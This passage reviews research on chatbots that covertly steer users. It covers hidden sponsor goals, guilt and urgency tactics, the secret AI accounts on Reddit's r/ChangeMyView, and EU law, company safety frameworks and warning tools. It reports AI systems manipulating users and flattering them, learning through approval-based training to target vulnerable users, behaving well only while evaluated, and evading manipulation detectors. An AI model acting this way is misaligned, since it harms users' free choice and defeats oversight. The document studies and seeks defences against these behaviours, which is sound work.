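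One version of the chatbot tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and urgency. With either manipulative version, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases, compared with 28% for the helpful version (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In emotional cases, the figures were about 42% and 13%.

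The researchers then looked for participants who mentioned ulterior motives in their written comments.

| Type of problem | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

In the financial problems, the list of tactics made people more likely to notice the manipulation but no more likely to switch to a harmful option. Perhaps shoppers recognise urgency and similar tactics from advertising. But each group had only about 38 people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% is six people. The differences in the emotional problems could easily be due to chance.

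Spontaneous comments miss people who noticed something but didn't mention it, while a direct question picks up people who became suspicious only when asked. The two methods still give broadly similar results for purchases, which is reassuring. Between 13 and 29% of people commented unprompted, and 22% of the book shoppers said yes when asked. Both results imply that most people notice nothing. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 76% to 87% of participants considered the manipulative chatbots helpful.

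### What changes when people know

Sabour's team revealed the hidden goals only after the final ratings, so their experiment can't show whether knowing about them earlier would have helped. The book experiment tested disclosure in two ways.

The first was the warning and labels. With them, the share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but that drop could be chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range for the true effect from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers ran the version with labels two weeks after the one without.

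The detection score rose to 35.1%, which still seems low given that the books were visibly labeled "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that openly sponsored advice wasn't biased. If so, the score understates how many knew about the sponsorship.

In the second test, after shopping, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Only 30 to 39% kept it, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, but barely changed among people who had used the search page.

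Most people who had kept a book still kept it, and about one in seven gave it up. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. This is weak evidence because most participants had never valued their choice at more than a dollar. Sponsorship was also assigned at random, so a participant who had followed the chatbot's advice might still have got a book she would enjoy.

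### Disclosing that a chatbot reads the body

Disclosure may change what people think of a persuader without changing how much it persuades them. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In one of the first two conversations and one of the last two, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. The headset looked and felt the same either way. After the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

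| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra persuasiveness that people attributed to the sensing chatbot, on a 7-point scale | 1.42 points | 0.33 points |
| Movement of opinion towards the chatbot's position | No detectable difference between the two halves | |

Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The sensing version also came with extra instructions, so the sensing itself may not explain the difference.

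Participants learned from the disclosure that the chatbot could use their signals, but not when or how it was doing so. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". In one of the two later conversations, the chatbot wasn't receiving any signals, although participants had reason to think it was.

Because disclosure always came halfway through, practice or boredom could explain the lower ratings. The sample is also too small to rule out a useful effect on opinions. Wei and colleagues recommend making the disclosure to only half of the participants, which would separate its effect from that of the passage of time.

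### Warnings that did reduce persuasion

Experiments on political opinions have used that design, with more encouraging results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly selected some of 3,208 Americans to see a short warning before they talked to a chatbot. They were warned that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced that change by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37 to 59%).

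Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This had no detectable extra effect, so people may not need to know a persuader's exact aim to resist it.

The political warning may have had more effect than the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels because it described how the chatbot might behave, while the labels described the books. People also came to the political conversations with an opinion to defend. A shopper choosing among unfamiliar books has little basis for disagreeing with the chatbot, since it provides most of what she knows about them.

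In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

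But the researchers had told this chatbot to be truthful, and it was arguing for what most academic economists believe, so the message made people more resistant to accurate information. It also slightly lowered their trust in chatbots generally, which Orchinik and Rand's warning did not detectably do. A good warning would make people more selective, but these experiments measured only whether people became harder to persuade. Measuring selectivity would require giving the same warning before both honest and misleading conversations.

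### Four months on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Unlike participants in a laboratory study, the forum's users did not know they were being studied. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked and analyses 1,532 of its comments, which the forum's moderators later released.

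For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model compared them and picked one. The system posted only that one, after a random delay. As in other searches that use a simulated audience, users never saw the other 15. One version also guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailored its reply to them.

Reddit users did not notice the AI persuasion experiment, according to The Decoder, but nobody surveyed them, so some may have had suspicions they kept to themselves. Reddit said it hadn't known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of an earlier 404 Media story, reports that automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of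 the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling whoever ran them. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote.

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

Individual users had little evidence to judge from, because the 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 discussions and a typical reader would have seen them one at a time. With the whole archive, Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, and that the accounts relied on appeals to authority more than human commenters did. The pooling asymmetry applies here too, although outsiders eventually got the pooled data.

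The moderators objected to the lack of consent and to the invented identities, which one of them called deceptive (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Human researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, so the software alone was not to blame (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, 2025). The moderators also rejected the defence that nobody had done such an experiment before. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's research on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and no unwitting users.

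Reddit considered legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher and said the results would not be published. Research on the subject might still have been possible if the researchers had disclosed the AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) report in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that their bot had this effect even when people knew it was an AI.

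The results remain hard to check. The draft paper estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The paper measured persuasion by counting the awards users give to comments that change their minds. The Decoder reports an 18% success rate for the best version and a total of 1,783 comments, about 250 more than the moderators released. The archive also doesn't record which version wrote which comment, so outsiders can't test whether personal tailoring helped.

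Someone could probably still run a similar operation. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks an account to prove it is run by a person only when Reddit already suspects it is a bot.

### Sensing that something is wrong

People may react to steering without being able to say what they noticed. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked over 1,000 people to tell bots' posts from humans'. The participants did badly, yet AI-written text could still make them uncomfortable, a reaction that a test counting only correct identifications would miss.

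The eight-week experiment on hidden arguments about basic income used a more sensitive measure. Velez and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that the chatbot felt biased, without requiring them to name a topic. People who got the hidden arguments agreed slightly more than the control group, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (0.11 standard deviations each). But they said they trusted it about as much as the control group did, and they sent about as many messages.

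Such small reactions would not protect one user much, but they could matter to a company with millions of users. The company could also learn from them to steer more subtly. Velez's team generated openly persuasive replies to messages that had led the chatbot to bring up basic income. A reward model trained to predict users' preferences rated the original, subtle replies higher in 67% of pairs. Training on approval could therefore make steering less noticeable even if nobody intended that.

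### Do people get better at noticing?

Salvi and colleagues expect shoppers to become more alert as AI shopping spreads, but their experiment took about 11 minutes, too short to test this. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people working on emotional problems seemed to make more harmful switches in later conversations than in earlier ones. That is the opposite of what learning would produce, though the trend could be due to chance.

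Eight weeks is long enough to see some learning, but Velez and colleagues asked about bias only at the end, so their results don't show whether awareness changed. Trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, during the four weeks before the hidden arguments began. Familiarity may therefore make people less watchful at first, at least while the chatbot gives them no reason for suspicion.

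Surveying a new random sample of users each week, an approach that borrows from Google's work on ad blindness, would be better than asking the same people every week. Each person would be asked only once, because the question might prompt them to look for bias afterward. A control group with an honest chatbot would show how many people report bias when there is none.

By the formula for A/B tests, such a study would need about 816 people in each week's sample to detect a rise from 15% to 20% between two weeks in the share of users who notice. Velez and colleagues had 1,422 people in their hidden-persuasion group, too few for two such samples. A company with a popular chatbot could question 816 people every week, and it already knows what it has told the chatbot to promote.

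## What laws, laboratory tests and detection tools can catch in time

A company that runs a chatbot can find out how often users notice the chatbot steering them, but it may have commercial reasons not to. Regulators in the European Union can now look into this themselves. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions.

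### What the EU ban covers

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulative AI to apply. Someone must market or use an AI system, the system must use a manipulative technique, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour or be intended to, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

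The technique can be subliminal, such as an image that flashes by too fast to see. It can also be deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", which the Commission takes to mean exploiting biases or personal weaknesses in ways that undermine free choice. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate because training on human feedback rewarded it, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did. It does not cover behaviour that is merely incidental if the company took suitable precautions. A technique can also count if users notice it but can't resist it.

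Material distortion means that people become substantially less able to make an informed decision and therefore choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. An authority can act before this happens if the system is likely to cause it. The persuasive chatbot in the Kindle experiment might meet this condition, since it led many shoppers to books they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. However, Recital 29 of the Act exempts common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws.

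The same chatbot would almost certainly not meet the ban's harm condition, because the worst outcome was a disappointing e-book. The Commission's guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm, including harm that builds up slowly, and give weight to how many people it affects. But they also require a significant effect on individuals in each case. A system that costs ten million people €5 each might therefore fall outside the ban, while one that ruins a few hundred people would not. Automated search that avoids complaints is more likely to cause small losses to many people than large losses to a few.

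Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days. This three-week deadline is slightly longer than a typical A/B test, and it starts only after the authority has built its case.

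The ban took effect in February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on enforcing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives a date one year earlier, probably because the Act's provisions on fines already applied then. In May 2026 member states were still choosing their authorities, and they had told the Commission that they lacked practical cases for judging the ban. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warns that enforcement may be uneven because the Act leaves much of it to individual countries.

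### Proving a breach when the stimulus keeps changing

Suppose a shopping assistant rewrites its sales pitch every week and adapts it to each customer. An investigator who saves one conversation has evidence about one customer in one week. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out on its page *Prohibited practices* that authorities also have to assess every case individually.

The ban applies to the system rather than to a particular message, and an investigator need only show that the system's objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The investigator can look for the objective in what the company told the system to maximise, which probably changes much less often than the sales pitch. In the Amazon case, too, successive versions of the page could share the same legal fault.

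The effect is harder to prove, because the ban concerns decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken". A transcript doesn't show what a customer would have bought from a neutral assistant. A randomised experiment can show this, at least on average, and a large company has probably run many of them as A/B tests, which could be the best evidence against it.

A regulator may not find that evidence. The Act's record-keeping and automatic logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and an ordinary shopping assistant probably isn't one. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has also postponed the main high-risk requirements.

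Averages can also hide the harm. If a system manipulates only the 2% of users who seem vulnerable, an investigator who poses as an ordinary customer will find nothing. Sampling real users at random works better. The chance that n of them include nobody from the 2% is

0.98ⁿ

which falls below 5% when n reaches 149. Records from 149 users would therefore probably include at least one victim, though someone would still have to recognise the manipulation. For highly personalised systems, the European Commission allows authorities to judge the effect on specific individuals instead of the average user.

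A company can't defend a live experiment as research, because the research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The exemption can cover testing tactics on simulated people before release. The company has to comply once it puts the resulting system on the market, but by then the system may have tried thousands of tactics that no user or regulator ever saw.

### Rules that don't require significant harm

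Other EU laws may be better suited to small losses. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A violation doesn't require significant harm. But the article applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and not to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

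For a shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor, consumer law is probably the more useful of the two. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies if a practice is likely to make an average consumer make a buying decision they otherwise wouldn't. According to the AI Act guidelines, EU judges have ruled that accurate information can be misleading if a seller presents it in a distorting way. That could cover an assistant that says only true things about every book but describes the unsponsored ones flatly.

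These laws also take time to enforce. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. Anyone could see that checkmark, so a case against a design that differed by user and changed every week would presumably take longer.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would tighten consumer rules on dark patterns and addictive design. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would not become law until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. For comparison, the AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect almost four years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

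Some groups want the AI Act itself to do more about AI-enabled dark patterns. In its 2026 report, the European Commission replied that existing laws already cover the most harmful cases, but it promised to monitor these designs and AI companions closely. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. This disclosure doesn't reveal a hidden sponsor. In Tomaino's experiments, people also argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI.

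### Testing a model before release

AI companies also set their own limits. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that defines which capabilities require extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale, so an assistant that oversells e-books would fall far below it.

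Researchers at the company described how to test for this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. When told to manipulate, the model could change beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, and results differed between countries and subjects. Counting tactics in transcripts therefore cannot replace experiments on people, which take longer and have to be repeated for each setting.

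OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four main risk categories since 2023. OpenAI said that the framework deals with severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It planned to rely on other measures, including investigations of misuse and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

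OpenAI's framework requires, among other criteria, that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that works through many small steps usually won't meet this criterion, however large the total harm. OpenAI still had a reasonable case for dropping persuasion from the framework, since nobody has shown persuasion by AI causing harm on the scale the framework describes. Nine days after publishing the new framework, the company began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old persuasion tests probably wouldn't have caught the flattery, because they mostly measured how well a model could persuade people, not how readily it agreed with them.

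### What changes after the test

A test before release examines a system at one moment, but the company may later change the instructions, let the system remember each user or add a bandit algorithm that chooses between replies. Any of these changes can alter the system's behaviour without retraining the model. OpenAI, for example, reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing its system prompt.

An invented example shows how quickly a test result could go out of date. Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 3 points in testing and the company's limit is 10. If each later iteration strengthens the effect by 5%, the chatbot passes the limit in round 25, because

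3 × 1.05²⁵ ≈ 10.2.

That takes less than a month with daily iterations and almost a year with two-week A/B tests. If each round adds only 0.3%, the average gain from a successful test at Airbnb, it takes about 400 rounds. How often a company should repeat its tests therefore depends on how fast the system improves in use, which a pre-release test can't measure.

A test can also miss behaviour that is already there. The therapy chatbot that targeted vulnerable users passed standard tests, and human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training had made those answers convincing. The Commission's guidelines also mention that a system could recognise an evaluation and behave well until it ends. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique, which the ban could cover if significant harm is likely.

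### A watchdog beside the chat

A software tool can monitor a chatbot after release and warn the user before she acts. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate language model detects manipulation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. For 10 of its 28 replies, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern, such as flattery, an invented memory or a glowing description of one hotel next to a dull description of another.

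Five groups of 30 people got different kinds of help. They could also click a flag beside any reply they found manipulative.

| Help | Followed the steered advice | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

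Half of the people without help chose the hotel that the chatbot favoured, although it cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those given the dismissible warning. This was the only kind of help that reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain, but the groups were too small to show that it works better than the others.

People who got the dismissible warning resisted more but didn't flag more replies. They may have seen no reason to flag something the warning had already pointed out, but they also didn't rate dark patterns as more common when asked afterwards. A warning may therefore change a user's decision without helping her understand what was going on. If so, she would be no better prepared for a chatbot without warnings.

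### Too many false alarms

In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 planned dark patterns and raised 4.1 alarms on the 18 other replies. About a third of its alarms were therefore false, if the researchers' script is taken as the truth. (The chatbot didn't always follow the script, so some of these errors may not be real.)

A much smaller share of the detector's alarms would be correct in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is manipulative and the detector's error rates stay the same. In 1,000 replies, it would catch about 9 of the 10 manipulative ones and raise about 224 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. People would soon learn to ignore them, as they do security warnings. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 23% to below 1% before most alarms were correct.

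Tests before release can also overstate how well a detector works. Poonsiriwong's team chose its detector from nine models because it agreed with the script on 92% of replies in a trial, but agreement fell to about 80% with real participants.

### Warnings from a near-perfect detector

A second trial, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), bypassed the problem of detection to test how much warnings could help. In the trial, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. Before each reply, it wrote a private plan that named any tactic it would use, and the warning tool, DISARM, read the plan.

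After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small labels marked each later reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a label highlighted the relevant phrase and showed an explanation of how the tactic worked and the chatbot's possible goal.

People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. With DISARM, people also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale) and were less inclined to act on its advice. Yet they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives about one-sixth as often as its statements.

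No real company would let an outside tool read its chatbot's plans to manipulate people. Smith's team also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's agreement with them was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11). The two people who checked AI Watchdog's cruder dark patterns had reached 0.78. As manipulation gets subtler, even trained readers may no longer agree on whether it is there, so a system that searches for tactics the detector misses could find many.

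It is also unclear how much the detailed labels added, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning roughly halved persuasion without a detector. A group that saw only DISARM's opening notice would have shown whether the rest was worth building. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the trial also can't show whether false warnings would have made people reject good advice.

Even an accurate detection tool has to read private conversations, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that it could identify who is easiest to steer, or steer users itself. They want such tools to run on the user's own device and be independently audited.

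### Telling the model to be accurate

A company can also reduce manipulation before any user has to notice it. Costello and colleagues tested this in their third conspiracy experiment, with 818 people, by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when the model argued for the conspiracy | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
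| Fall in belief when it argued against | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when it argued for the conspiracy | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The figures without the instruction come from a separate experiment with the same model. The instruction made the case for the conspiracy about two-thirds less effective and left the case against it roughly as effective as before. Most warnings are less selective and can weaken good arguments as well as bad ones.

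In about 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the conspiracy as instructed. Once it began listing accurate facts, it often argued against the conspiracy instead, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. By a rough calculation, these conversations account for a little under half of the improvement. The rest came from conversations in which the model still argued for the conspiracy but persuaded people less.

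Accuracy can't prevent the remaining 4.6 points. A model can select suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Checking each claim won't expose this, because each claim may be true. A shopping assistant could follow the instruction perfectly and still mention only the weaknesses of unsponsored books.

The instruction also protects people only if whoever controls the model wants it to be accurate. In a later experiment, Costello's team allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of conversations and made few false claims. The other three argued for it in 88 to 97% of conversations, and between 41 and 89% of their claims were false. Developers can therefore build in some resistance to such instructions, and laboratories can test for it before release.

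### Which delay each remedy would shorten

Several other remedies would act on different parts of the mismatch. Most remain untested as protection against manipulation.

| Remedy | Delay it could shorten | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment records open to auditors | The time outsiders need to prove what a system does | Untested |
| Long-running control groups | The time before a company sees the lasting effect of its changes | Works for measuring how users adapt; untested as a safeguard |
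| Limits on message length and pace | The wait before a listener has time to check a claim | One experiment, which limited both together |
| Limits on what a system may optimise | None directly, but they restrict the search itself | Small training experiments; untested as a rule |

Open records would list each version, who saw it, what the company was trying to improve and what happened. Regulators could then start with the kind of evidence that the FTC took years to obtain from Amazon. They could also check behaviour logs for signs of steering, as George and colleagues propose. Auditors would have to sample, because reviewing the 100,000 tests that a very large platform runs in a year, at ten minutes each, would take more than nine people working full time. Companies would also worry about trade secrets and users' privacy.

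The most serious objection to open records is that staff will write less down if they expect an auditor to read it. The Amazon case relied heavily on candid memos, and staff would probably stop writing those. A company would find it harder to hide the results of its experiments, because falsifying them would mislead its own staff about what works.

A long-running control group is a random set of users who don't get the latest changes for a year or more. Suppose a platform with 10 million users holds back 1% of them. Because the other group is so much larger, it contributes almost no random error, and the factor of 16 in the formula for A/B tests falls to about 8. The smallest detectable change is then

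d = √(8p(1 − p)/n).

If a platform withholds a year of changes from a control group of 100,000 people, and 5% of them make a purchase, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.2 percentage points. The platform gives up a year of improvements for these users, who may miss useful features. Because the comparison measures the combined effect of hundreds of changes, it can show that something has gone wrong but not what. The platform would also have to measure more than purchases, for instance by asking both groups whether they regret what they bought.

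Limits on length and pace are the only remedy in the table with direct evidence from live conversations, where they removed AI's lead over coached debaters. But people often want long answers, and a cap would weaken a true case as much as a false one. A cap might also do little against shorter forms of steering, such as a flat description of a rival product. A regulator could apply the limits only where a company has a stake in the user's decision, but someone would have to define those cases.

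Rules could limit what a system may optimise, for example by prohibiting companies from training a chatbot on sales of sponsored products or adapting it to signs that a user is vulnerable. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models misled people far less often when rewarded for correctness, which gives some reason for optimism. But correctness is much harder to define for advice about a friendship than for a programming problem. Such limits would also make companies lose some real improvements, because people buy and approve of things that help them.

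A company barred from maximising sales could get around such a rule by maximising visits to the checkout page instead, which would favour many of the same tactics. The rule would also have to require open records, so that a regulator could check what each system was trained to do and which results were used to update it.
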